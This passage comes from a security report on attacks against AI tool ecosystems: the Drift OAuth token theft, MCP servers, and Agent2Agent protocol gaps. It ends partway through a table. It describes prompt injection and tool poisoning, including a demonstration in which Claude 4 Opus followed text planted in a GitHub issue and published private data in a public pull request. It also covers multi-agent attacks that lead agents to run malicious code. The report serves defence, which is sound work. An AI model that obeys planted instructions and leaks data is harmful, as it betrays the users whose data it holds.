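Keeping secrets out of the build system is difficult because the job that publishes a package needs permission to do so. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer reach the publishing credentials. That addresses the March attack, but in October the attacker still found tokens in the jobs of other LiteLLM repositories, and anyone able to add code to a repository could make its jobs expose them. PyPI also warns against jobs that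 outsiders can trigger, since attackers have hidden commands in the titles of proposed changes.

None of these measures would have made up for the uncancelled master key and an owner's token in an experimental system. LiteLLM responded by removing every member but one from its GitHub organisation and revoking all its tokens. Users who installed a malicious version also have to replace their credentials, because deleting the package does not cancel copied keys. After the October release, LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files before checking for the package with Python's own installer, because the check would otherwise run the malware again. It also advised them to rebuild the environment from scratch, preferably.

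## The Salesloft Drift token theft of 2025

Drift is an AI chat service that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and help their sales teams. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens, which connected Drift to its customers' other systems, to copy the customers' records. The attacker did not have to break into those companies, because each had already given Drift permission to read its data.

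### Why customers connected Drift to their records

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought the chat tool Drift in 2024. According to The Record, customers typically connected Drift to other systems to keep track of their dealings with the people it talked to. For many customers, the most important of these was Salesforce, an online service where companies keep their contacts, possible sales and support tickets. A chat tool is more useful when it can read more of these records, so customers have a reason to give it broad access.

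Drift's connection to Salesforce was optional. The security company Sophos used Drift without it and said this had significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025).

### How an OAuth grant works

To connect Drift to Salesforce, an administrator opened Drift's settings, logged in to Salesforce and authorised the connection. Salesforce, which held the data, then issued tokens to Drift. OAuth commonly uses an access token, which accompanies each request for data and usually expires fairly soon, and a refresh token, which lets the application get a new access token without another login. The refresh token may work until someone cancels it, so the two together can act as a long-lived credential.

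The access a token gives depends on its scope (the list of permissions that the administrator approves) and on the rights of the account behind the connection. Microsoft (2026) found that attackers who abused such connections inherited the privileges of both the user and the application. An application that a senior administrator connects may therefore read almost everything the company stores on the connected platform.

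The administrator's password and second login factor protect only the moment of approval. After that, Salesforce checks the token, and a program with a valid one doesn't have to log in. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that such tokens also last longer than ordinary sessions. In many cases, changing the password doesn't end the access, because the token exists so that the application can work without the password. Someone has to cancel the token.

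Attackers can also trick employees into granting access. From mid-2025, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve a malicious application disguised as Salesforce's Data Loader tool. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the theft of largely public business contact details from one of its Salesforce databases in June 2025. A second login factor does little to stop this method because a real employee completes the login.

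### From a GitHub account to the customers' data

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response company, to investigate, and published the findings on its *Trust Center*. The intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. They also used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and copied some that Salesloft had stored in environment variables. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and obtained the OAuth tokens of Drift's customers.

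According to The Hacker News (2025), nobody yet knew in early September how the intruder had got into the GitHub account. Salesloft did not explain this in its summary of the finished investigation. It dated the first suspicious activity to 22 March, four and a half months before the attacker began using the tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the attack, describes large data exports from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected.

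Eight days later, Google found that this was wrong. The attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Elastic found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that the email connection had exposed one mailbox. A customer who relied on the first notice could have started looking for such an intrusion more than a week late.

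The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of over 700 potentially impacted organisations, and 22 companies had confirmed an impact by early September. The gap is unsurprising, since a company that lost only sales contacts may see little reason to announce it. Later accounts have tended to drop "potentially". Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), for example, describes more than 700 organisations as compromised.

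### Credentials inside support tickets

The records were valuable partly because they contained other credentials. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker was mainly looking for these, including passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure and used Drift on its website, published the most detailed account from a victim.

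| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 9 August, 11:51 | Tested a Cloudflare customer's API token, which turned out to be invalid |
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential and listed the types of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Examined the structure of the support tickets and ran a first broad query |
| 14 August | Counted accounts and contacts, studied how staff handled tickets and looked up Salesforce's usage limits |
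| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the tickets |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Exported the text of the tickets from a new internet address, then deleted the export job |

The export took just over three minutes. It contained the subject and text of each ticket and the customer's contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put credentials in tickets, but they sometimes paste in a log or a key. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let programs act on a customer's account. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

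The figure of 104 probably understates what the attacker got, because Cloudflare's search tools were designed to recognise its own secrets, and customers might also have pasted passwords for other services into their tickets. Cloudflare therefore told customers, some of whom may never have used Drift or Salesforce, to treat anything they had shared in a ticket as compromised.

Cloudflare could not determine the source of the invalid token tested on 9 August, but suggested that it might have come from another Drift customer's records. If so, the attacker was already trying credentials taken from one victim against other companies.

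Cancelling Drift's tokens did not cancel the credentials in the stolen records. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal, head of security at the software company AppOmni, says this is why victims were still suffering months later. The food-delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and an extortion demand in January 2026, and press reports linked the demand to data from the Drift theft.

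The intruder at Cloudflare used TruffleHog, a free tool for finding secrets in text that Larsen and colleagues also recommend to victims. A company can run such a scanner over its support tickets before an attacker does, delete the credentials it finds and ask the owners to replace them. Warning customers when they paste something that looks like a key into a ticket would keep some credentials out of the tickets.

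### How much of the attack concerned AI

The attacker did not manipulate Drift's language model or send it any prompts. The tokens would have worked the same way if Drift had been a calendar or mailing-list tool, and most of the defences would have been the same.

AI matters mainly because it gives companies a reason to grant access. A company may connect a chat assistant to its records so that the assistant can draw on them, and an agent with permissions for several services would give a thief more access than Drift did. AI products may also keep their own copies of the data. When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft as a precaution, Salesloft's AI agents kept working on records they had copied earlier. Cancelling a token does not delete data that a supplier already holds. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main application, so these copies were apparently safe this time.

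### Gainsight, Klue and ConnectWise

Attackers have since used stolen tokens from at least two other suppliers to reach their customers' Salesforce records.

| Supplier | Period of misuse | How the attackers got in | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | August 2025 | Through Salesloft's GitHub account | Over 700 organisations potentially affected |
| Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships | From late October 2025 | Reportedly with secrets from the Drift theft | Over 200 Salesforce instances |
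| Klue, a market-intelligence service | June 2026 | With an old credential from an abandoned test | Victims include Huntress and Recorded Future |

TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* links the Gainsight theft to the earlier Drift theft. If the link is right, the attackers used credentials stolen through one supplier to get into a second, and from there reached the second supplier's customers. Early estimates of the damage differed. Nudge Security reported on 21 November that Gainsight knew of only three affected organisations, whereas Google counted more than 200 affected Salesforce instances (separate customer copies of the software). People using the name ShinyHunters claimed that the Drift and Gainsight thefts together had reached nearly 1,000 organisations, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

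The Klue attackers got in on 11 June 2026 with a long-dormant credential. They then added code to Klue's service that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services (Help Net Security, *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*, 2026). Klue sent a general alert on 13 June without saying which customers were affected. Three days later staff at Huntress, a security company, received emails giving them 48 hours to respond. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and other sales data.

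Klue's chief executive said there was no evidence that the attackers had reached customer content stored in Klue itself. That may well be true, but it does not help a customer whose records were in Salesforce. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) lists the security company Tanium among Klue's victims. The Hacker News also names Tanium among the companies exposed through Drift, so Tanium may have lost data twice through different suppliers.

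Attackers used AI in a later attack on a supplier. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX, a tool whose AI agents plan and carry out attacks, in a supply-chain compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The group also tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations.

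### Restricting where a token works

The best evidence for any single defence comes from Okta, a company that sells login software and was a Drift customer. Okta had set its Salesforce account to accept Drift's token only from a list of approved internet addresses. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attacker tried a stolen token from another address and Salesforce refused it. Okta is reporting its own success, but the actual attacker tested the defence with a stolen token, which is stronger evidence than most security advice has.

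Few companies do the same. Salesforce supports such lists, and both Drift and Gainsight had published their addresses before the attacks, but many other online services lack the feature. CyberScoop describes the work as manual and often laborious, and every supplier has to cooperate. The method also fails if the attacker sends requests from the supplier's own network. The Klue attackers could run code on Klue's servers, so an address list might not have stopped them.

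Another method ties the token to one client program. The program signs each request with a private key, and the service refuses any request without the right signature, so a copied token is useless by itself. Okta's products support a version of this called DPoP. It would have helped Drift's customers only if Drift had kept the private keys where the intruder could not read them, such as in one of the dedicated key services described earlier. Workload identity and credential proxies, the alternatives to stored keys discussed in connection with the Hugging Face intrusion, could also reduce the credentials a supplier has to store.

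### Limiting what a token can read

Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage even where the token worked. A tool that passes website visitors to a sales team probably does not need the text of every support ticket. Customers may have little say over the permissions a supplier requests, but they can connect the application through an account with few rights. Cloudflare advises companies not to use administrator accounts for suppliers.

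Companies also need a list of connected applications, because they forget old ones. SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, was among the victims, and Trend Micro infers that nobody had deactivated its token when the contract ended. Sophos reported that its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the exports. Microsoft now offers a tool that flags Salesforce applications with no activity for 90 days. The tool would not flag an application in daily use, as Drift was at Cloudflare, and it cannot show a customer the forgotten credentials inside a supplier's systems.

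### Noticing the theft and cancelling the tokens

Microsoft says that login monitoring provided little warning in these campaigns because the requests came from approved applications. At Cloudflare, an alert on large exports would have come too late, because the export took three minutes and ended before staff could respond. An alert on the first login from an unfamiliar address would have been much more useful, because that login came more than four days before the export. Microsoft's newer alerts cover both kinds of event for customers who have Salesforce's event monitoring.

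A cap on how much data each application can export, like RAND's limits on outgoing data for model weights, would work even if nobody responded in time. The cap has to be based on the application's normal activity, because the intruder at Cloudflare looked up Salesforce's general limits to stay within them.

When Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, they ended the attacker's access through Drift to all customers' Salesforce data at once, which no single customer could have done. This included Cloudflare, which learned of the problem only on 23 August. But the cancellation came 12 days after the first known export and two days after the last. Google had to cancel the Drift Email tokens separately, and customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to cancel each key themselves.

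Okta supports a proposed industry standard, IPSIE, that would let services share alerts about a stolen token and cancel it everywhere. This would shorten the delay between one platform's response and the next, but not the 12 days that passed before anyone acted.

Disconnecting a supplier also interrupts the work of that supplier's customers. When Salesforce cut off Salesloft's main product as well as Drift, sales teams temporarily lost access to their forecasts. Investigators found no sign that anyone had misused the main product's connection, and Salesforce later restored it, but Drift was still disconnected in February 2026.

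## Model Context Protocol servers as targets

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to connect many services to one AI application, often by adding a few lines to a settings file. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and other model providers have since adopted it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a count by the scanning company Censys of more than 21,000 MCP endpoints on the public internet in May 2026. An attacker can target the server at an endpoint, the program that connects to it or the text that passes between them.

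### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It runs the conversation with the model and controls which tools the model may use. Inside the host, a component called the client manages the connection to a server. The server is a separate program that offers tools, such as one for searching a mailbox and one for sending a message, and passes requests to the service behind the tools.

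When a session starts, the client requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. The host adds these to the text that the model reads. Suppose a user asks for the latest invoice from a supplier, and the list includes a tool that finds messages by sender. The model writes a request for that tool with the supplier's name. The client sends the request to the server, which searches the mailbox, and the host adds the result to the conversation.

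An MCP server gives the model tool descriptions before a tool runs and results afterward, and the model cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions in either. Padilla notes that models treat tool descriptions as trusted. In an attack called tool poisoning, a server's author hides an instruction in a description, such as an order to read a private file before every use of the tool. The model sees the descriptions from all connected servers together, so a poisoned one can also influence how it uses another server's tools. Many more people can plant instructions in tool results, because a legitimate mail server, for example, will return whatever a stranger has written.

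### Where the credentials are

A local server runs on the user's computer. The host starts it like any other program, with the user's access to files, and nobody on the network can connect to it. Under the June revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, such servers should take their credentials from environment variables. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many tools require users to supply a long-lived key because some services do not support OAuth, and that this key may end up in an insecure configuration file.

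A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and clients reach it over the web. The client needs a credential for the server, and the server often needs another for the service behind it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 remote servers closely and found that 81 also logged in to a further service on the user's behalf. The operator of such a server may hold tokens for many users, as Drift did, and a thief who breaks into the server could take them all.

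### Private data in a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem with a public GitHub project by opening an issue, and the researchers opened one that contained instructions for an AI agent.

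Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the project's open issues. The model followed the planted text. It fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public project, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

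GitHub's server had worked correctly, carrying out the agent's requests with a valid token. The agent was the confused deputy, and GitHub could not have fixed the problem by changing the server's code. An attacker would have needed only a free GitHub account. The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own test account, and nobody lost any data.

### Why connections add up

In a post also called *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison lists three conditions for this kind of leak: the agent can see private data, it reads malicious instructions, and it can send data out. He calls the combination a "lethal trifecta". Many services supply only one of these conditions, so each looks harmless when the user connects it.

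A hypothetical assistant has seven connected services. Two bring in text from outsiders (web pages and public bug reports), three hold private data (company files, customer records and a calendar) and two can send data out (a public website and a chat channel shared with clients). A leak needs one service of each kind, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The user then adds an email connector, which reads messages from strangers, holds private correspondence and can send mail. It belongs to all three groups, so the number of combinations rises to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36.

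| Services connected | Bring in outsiders' text | Hold private data | Send data out | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| The seven and the email connector | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| The same, but the connector cannot send mail | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| The same, but no service can send anything out | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Adding email has tripled the number of combinations to 36, and 24 of them involve email. One requires only email, because a stranger's message could tell the agent to forward private mail to the stranger. GitHub's server was also enough by itself, since it could read public issues, open private repositories and publish pull requests.

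The number of combinations does not measure how likely a leak is, and an attacker needs only one. But the multiplication shows which removals help most. Disconnecting the calendar leaves 27 combinations, while removing every way for data to leave the system eliminates them all. Recognising every way out is difficult. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can leak private data, because an agent can include that data in the address it requests.

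### A connector that ran a server's commands

Early hosts could use only local servers. A program called mcp-remote let them reach remote ones by running on the user's computer, acting as a local server, and forwarding messages to the remote server. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

A remote server that requires a login sends mcp-remote the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. The flawed versions would also open addresses that were not web pages. On Windows they did so through PowerShell, a program that runs commands, so a malicious server could send a command in place of an address. JFrog's researchers showed full remote code execution on Windows. On macOS and Linux they could start programs but had little control over what those programs did.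 The attack did not involve the language model and worked before the agent had used any tools.

The attack could come from a malicious or hijacked server, or from someone on the same local network who alters the traffic of a user connected without encryption. JFrog considers unencrypted connections likely inside companies because people tend to trust servers there. The flaw affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. Developers of similar connectors should treat everything a server sends as untrusted, accept only ordinary web addresses for a login page, and never pass those addresses to a program that interprets commands.

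JFrog called this the first full remote code execution on a client in a realistic setting, but it too was a demonstration by researchers. MITRE's official record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), includes an assessment that lists no known exploitation, but that assessment dates from the day JFrog published the flaw.

### An email tool that copied its users' mail

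In a real attack, someone used a package called postmark-mcp to steal email. Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. The attacker took the code of its official MCP server from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. Koi, a security company, reports that 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every email to an address the attacker controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

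The copies could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. An agent using the tool would not have detected the copying, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the request and then reported success.

Koi estimated that the package diverted 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads, or 300, were in active use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The company calls this a guess. ThaiCERT gives only about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week for a package that had already gone through 15 versions. Some of those downloads must also have been of the clean versions. The real number of victims was therefore probably well below 300 organisations, and neither Koi nor Postmark has named one.

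Postmark describes the author as a malicious actor who impersonated the company and built up trust before adding the backdoor. Koi, however, found an engineer with a real name and a record of legitimate projects, and could not tell whether he had planned the theft from the start. If Koi is right, a background check would have found nothing wrong.

Postmark had not published its own server on npm, so users who searched there found only the copy. A company can prevent this by claiming its product's name on the main package sites, even if it distributes the product elsewhere. After Koi contacted the author, he deleted the package from npm, but users still had to remove installed copies themselves and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

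### How many servers lack authentication

Individual cases cannot show how common a weakness is. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined the instructions that developers publish with their servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of servers in the protocol's official registry. Zhou and colleagues contacted servers running on the internet, as did Padilla.

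| Study | Sample | Main result | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | Instruction files from 5,205 GitHub repositories | 53% of servers use fixed keys or tokens, 8.5% use OAuth | A language model classified the files, with no measured error rate |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers found through the search engines FOFA and Shodan | 40.55% have no authentication, 29% use fixed keys or tokens, 30.45% use OAuth | Two people reviewed 100 servers, and one was not an MCP server |
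| Padilla, August 2026 | 414 live remote servers found through eleven sources | 91.8% do not use OAuth | The author reviewed the strongest findings by hand |
| Kraishan, September 2026 | Code of 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers | 9.57% appear open to the network without authentication, or 6.83% after correction | One person labelled 294 findings and 120 files without findings |

Padilla's finding that 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth is the most striking figure but probably the least useful, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. In one of his scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. He also excluded any server that answered the opening message with an authentication error, so his sample contains too few servers with a login. This may explain why he found OAuth on about 8% of servers and Zhou and colleagues found it on 30%.

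Zhou and colleagues' figure of 40.55% is the better estimate for remote servers that search engines can find. The team checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, so the figure does not mean that 3,233 servers were leaking private data. But one server, which a company had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records with names and addresses.

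Kraishan's figure is lower partly because the registry includes local servers, which need no login. He also searched the code for suspicious patterns without contacting any server. He checked a sample of the alerts and found that 30 of 42 warnings about open servers were correct, and he based his correction on this result. Only 7 of 42 warnings about command injection, the kind of weakness in mcp-remote, were correct. Many published figures come from similar scanners without such a check, so they are best read as counts of alerts.

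Skverer works for Astrix, which sells products for managing credentials. About 30% of the repositories he collected were not real servers. The language model he used could not identify the type of credential for a further 26.4% of servers, so the true share with fixed keys may be higher than 53%. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which is where the OpenAI agents found a database password at Hugging Face.

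### Logins with flaws of their own

A server that uses OAuth may still be easy to attack. After a user approves a connection, the login server sends a one-time code to an address the client has registered, and the client exchanges the code for a token. Many MCP login servers let any program register itself automatically, which is convenient when users have dozens of different hosts. On 114 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, anyone could anonymously register any address. An attacker could register their own address, send a user a link to the genuine login page, and receive the code when the user approved.

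All 119 servers tested had at least one confirmed flaw. The team could test only servers that allowed automatic registration and on which they could complete a login, so the result may not hold for the rest of the 2,428 servers with OAuth in the full sample. The flaws are well supported, since the researchers checked all 379 alerts from their tool by hand and rejected 54. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. To fix the registration flaw, login servers should accept only approved types of address. The approval page should also show the user where the code will go, which it did not do on 72 of the 119 servers.

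### Searching for poisoned descriptions

Estimates of tool poisoning range from 0% to 11% of servers. Kraishan found no cases among 14,353 servers. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported it in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, and Padilla flagged 47 of 414 servers (11%).

Kraishan's scanner was designed to ignore harmless wording, such as a description that warns the model against obeying instructions in a document. But it could recover tool descriptions from only 4,238 of about 13,000 code repositories, so his count of zero covers far fewer servers than the headline suggests. Padilla's 47 servers each had a finding in that category, which is not a confirmed attack. He judged only 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds worth reporting to their developers. Obvious poisoning therefore seems rare in the official registry, but a scanner that looks for known phrases would miss a subtly worded description.

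### What the protocol's revisions changed

The first version of the protocol did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, which made some sense while most servers ran on the user's own computer. Later revisions have mainly improved the login process.

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation | Weakness they address |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Adopts OAuth for web connections, with a one-time secret that ties each login to the program that began it | Fixed keys and intercepted login codes |
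| June 2025 | Makes each token name the server it is for, and servers must check this | Tokens reused at another server |
| November 2025 | Prefers clients that identify themselves through a document at their own web address, and lets servers ask for further permissions when needed | Impersonated clients and overly broad permissions |
| July 2026 | Makes clients check which login server has answered and keep each one's credentials separate | Codes or credentials sent to the wrong login server |

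In their announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers call the July 2026 revision the largest since launch. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the login rules needed more work because a typical deployment can involve several clients, servers and backend services that belong to different organisations. A client that deals with several login servers might be tricked into giving one of them a code that another had issued. The specification's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) therefore advises login servers to include their names in replies, and requires clients to compare the name they receive with the one they expected. If the genuine server leaves out its name, the client has nothing to compare.

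According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, the revision also deprecates automatic registration, the source of the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found. The flaw will not disappear quickly, because automatic registration remains available for login servers that do not support the replacement, and existing servers will not change until their operators update them. The June 2025 version made authorisation optional, which helps to explain why so many servers in the 2026 studies still had none.

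Better logins would have done little about the attacks described earlier. The agent in the GitHub demonstration had a valid token, the postmark-mcp users had deliberately let the tool send their mail, and the flaw in mcp-remote was in the login step. The November 2025 change, listed as incremental scope consent in the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, might have helped in the GitHub case. If the token had at first covered only the public repository, the agent would have had to request access to the private ones, and the user might have wondered why.

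### Whether models still follow planted text

The GitHub attack would have failed if the model had ignored the issue's instructions. Invariant Labs chose Claude 4 Opus because it was then a new model with extensive safety training, and reported that fairly simple planted text still manipulated it. Many ready-made prompt injection detectors also missed the attack. But this was one successful attack on one model in May 2025, which does not establish how often it would have worked even then. Newer models may well resist such attacks better. In Fogel and colleagues' 2026 tests of altered chat templates, hidden instructions still controlled models' tools, although those instructions came from the template, which is more trusted than a stranger's bug report.

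Even a very resistant model would remain vulnerable, because planting text costs attackers almost nothing. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model follows a planted instruction once in 200 attempts, and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who gets 200 such texts in front of agents has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A 99.5% success rate, though good in most tests, is poor protection for a company's private files. Defences that limit what a deceived agent can do are therefore worth having, however well the latest model scores.

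### Defences and their costs

| Defence | GitHub demonstration | mcp-remote flaw | postmark-mcp theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved server list | No effect, since the server was GitHub's own | Blocks unknown servers, but not a hijacked one | Helps if the list fixes the version and someone reviews updates |
| Fewer permissions | Prevents it if the token opens only the public repository | Limits the damage if the connector runs in a restricted account | No effect, since the tool has to send mail |
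| Human confirmation | Prevents it if the user reads the requests | No effect | No effect, since the server added the copy after approval |
| Keeping outsiders' text away from private data | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |

A list of approved servers that records only their names gives weak protection. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry and found that 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different internet host under the same name. He thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client could distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also does not record tool descriptions, so it cannot show when they change. An organisation therefore has to keep its own record of each server's version, host and tool descriptions, and have the client raise an alert when any of them differs from that record.

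That is a lot of work, because half of the servers that changed at all did so on the day of their first release. Fixing a server's version also delays repairs such as the one to mcp-remote, much as waiting periods do for ordinary packages. An organisation cannot fix the version of a remote server at all, because the operator can change the code at any time. Reviewers cannot rely on popularity either, since Kraishan found no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code.

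Narrower permissions usually take less effort, and they work even if the model is deceived. A user who wants help with one public project can give the agent a token for that project alone. Invariant Labs objects that fixed token permissions are too rigid for agents whose tasks vary, and recommends rules that adapt as the agent works. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but the objection is fair, because a user who needs a different repository every hour will probably create one token for all of them.

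Human confirmation depends on users' attention. Claude Desktop asked by default before each tool call, and Invariant Labs observes that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. An agent that works through thirty bug reports may trigger thirty harmless prompts before the one that matters. Hosts could ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing something or writing to a new recipient. A user would be much more likely to read a single question about a public pull request that contains their salary. Even an attentive user can judge only what the host displays, and hosts never displayed the hidden copy in postmark-mcp.

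The strongest protection against planted text is to ensure that no session contains all the conditions for a leak. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, so an agent that has read a stranger's issue in a public repository cannot then open a private one. The user has to start a new session to switch repositories, and the agent can no longer do work that spans them, such as checking whether a bug in one also affects another. The separation also has to cover anything passed between sessions, including messages to other agents.

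Some products cannot be divided in this way. The support agent in the invented shop has to read a customer's message, look up that customer's order and write back, so it needs text from outsiders, private data and a way to send data out, all in the same conversation. The shop can still apply the limits on records and refunds suggested in the first section, and send replies only to the address on the customer's record. A planted instruction could then reveal little more than customers already know about themselves.

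## Agents that act on other agents' messages

Developers connect agents to other agents as well as to tools. An agent that receives a message from another agent usually can't tell who first asked for the work, or whether the sender has just read a hostile web page. An attacker who deceives one agent may therefore be able to use the others' tools and data.

### How agents find and instruct each other

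Within one product, a coordinator typically divides the user's task among helper agents with different tools, such as one that browses the web and another that reads files or runs code. The coordinator reads their reports and decides what to do next. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, helpers carry out a coordinator's instructions without checking them independently. This is efficient, and fairly safe as long as nothing hostile reaches the coordinator.

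Agents from different organisations need a common way to find and message each other. In April 2025, Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to provide one, and in June it handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation dates the first stable version, 1.0, to March 2026.

Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its address, its skills and the login it requires. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes a typical exchange, in which a client agent fetches the card, chooses one of the connections listed there and sends a message. The remote agent may open a task and eventually returns a result that other agents can use or pass on. The client never sees how the remote agent works. Companies want this secrecy, but it prevents the client from checking what happens to its data.

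The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* suggests wide adoption, but API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found only 65 organisations that publish an agent card. A client that follows the standard can read the cards of only ten of them. A count of public cards misses private networks, but open connections between different companies' agents seem uncommon.

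### What Agent2Agent verifies

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined the version 1.0 specification. The researchers used language models to turn it into a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in and 76 moves between them. They then searched the map for attacks that would work even if every participant followed every rule and used every optional protection. Of 15 distinct candidates that passed an automated check, they confirmed 11 by hand, all of them gaps in the written rules. They did not attack running products, whose developers may have added checks of their own.

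| Question | What version 1.0 provides | What it leaves to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this card? | An optional signature | Signing, checking and choosing which keys to trust |
| Can the agent do what its card claims? | Nothing | Any test of the claim |
| Who is calling? | A place to list login methods | Whether to require a login |
| May the caller see this task? | A compulsory check | The rules that decide the answer |
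| May the caller join this conversation? | No compulsory check | Recording who owns the conversation |
| Which user started the work? | Nothing | Passing the user's identity along |

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, describes the compulsory check as covering every operation. Lotfi and colleagues found that it covers tasks but not the conversations that group them. A logged-in client that learned the identifier of someone else's conversation could add a task to it and receive an answer based on the other client's data. Needing the identifier makes the attack harder. The server can prevent it by recording who created each conversation and refusing anyone the owner has not admitted.

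The missing user identity is harder to repair because every agent in a chain has to cooperate. Suppose a user asks agent A for help, A passes the work to B, and B passes part of it to C. C can identify B but not A or the user. If C needs access to another service, its request for a login travels back through B and A, and the user sees a request from A. A hostile B could keep and reuse any credential that passes back through it. Lotfi and colleagues reported this problem and the conversation flaw to the protocol's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

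### A hostile page and a helpful coordinator

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. A user asked the agents to open a file or web page. The attacker controlled only its contents, which imitated an error message and steered the agents towards running malicious code. The researchers tried four models from OpenAI and Google and ran each variation ten times. Instead of running the attacker's program, the agent that runs code recorded a harmless marker.

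In the main test, a web page led the agents to download the malicious file. The attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. These averages are approximate. The paper gives 58% for one AutoGen set-up, although the rates it lists for the four models average about 77%.

| Model | User asks for malicious code directly | Web page, AutoGen (three set-ups) | Web page, Crew AI | Web page, MetaGPT |
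|---|---|---|---|---|
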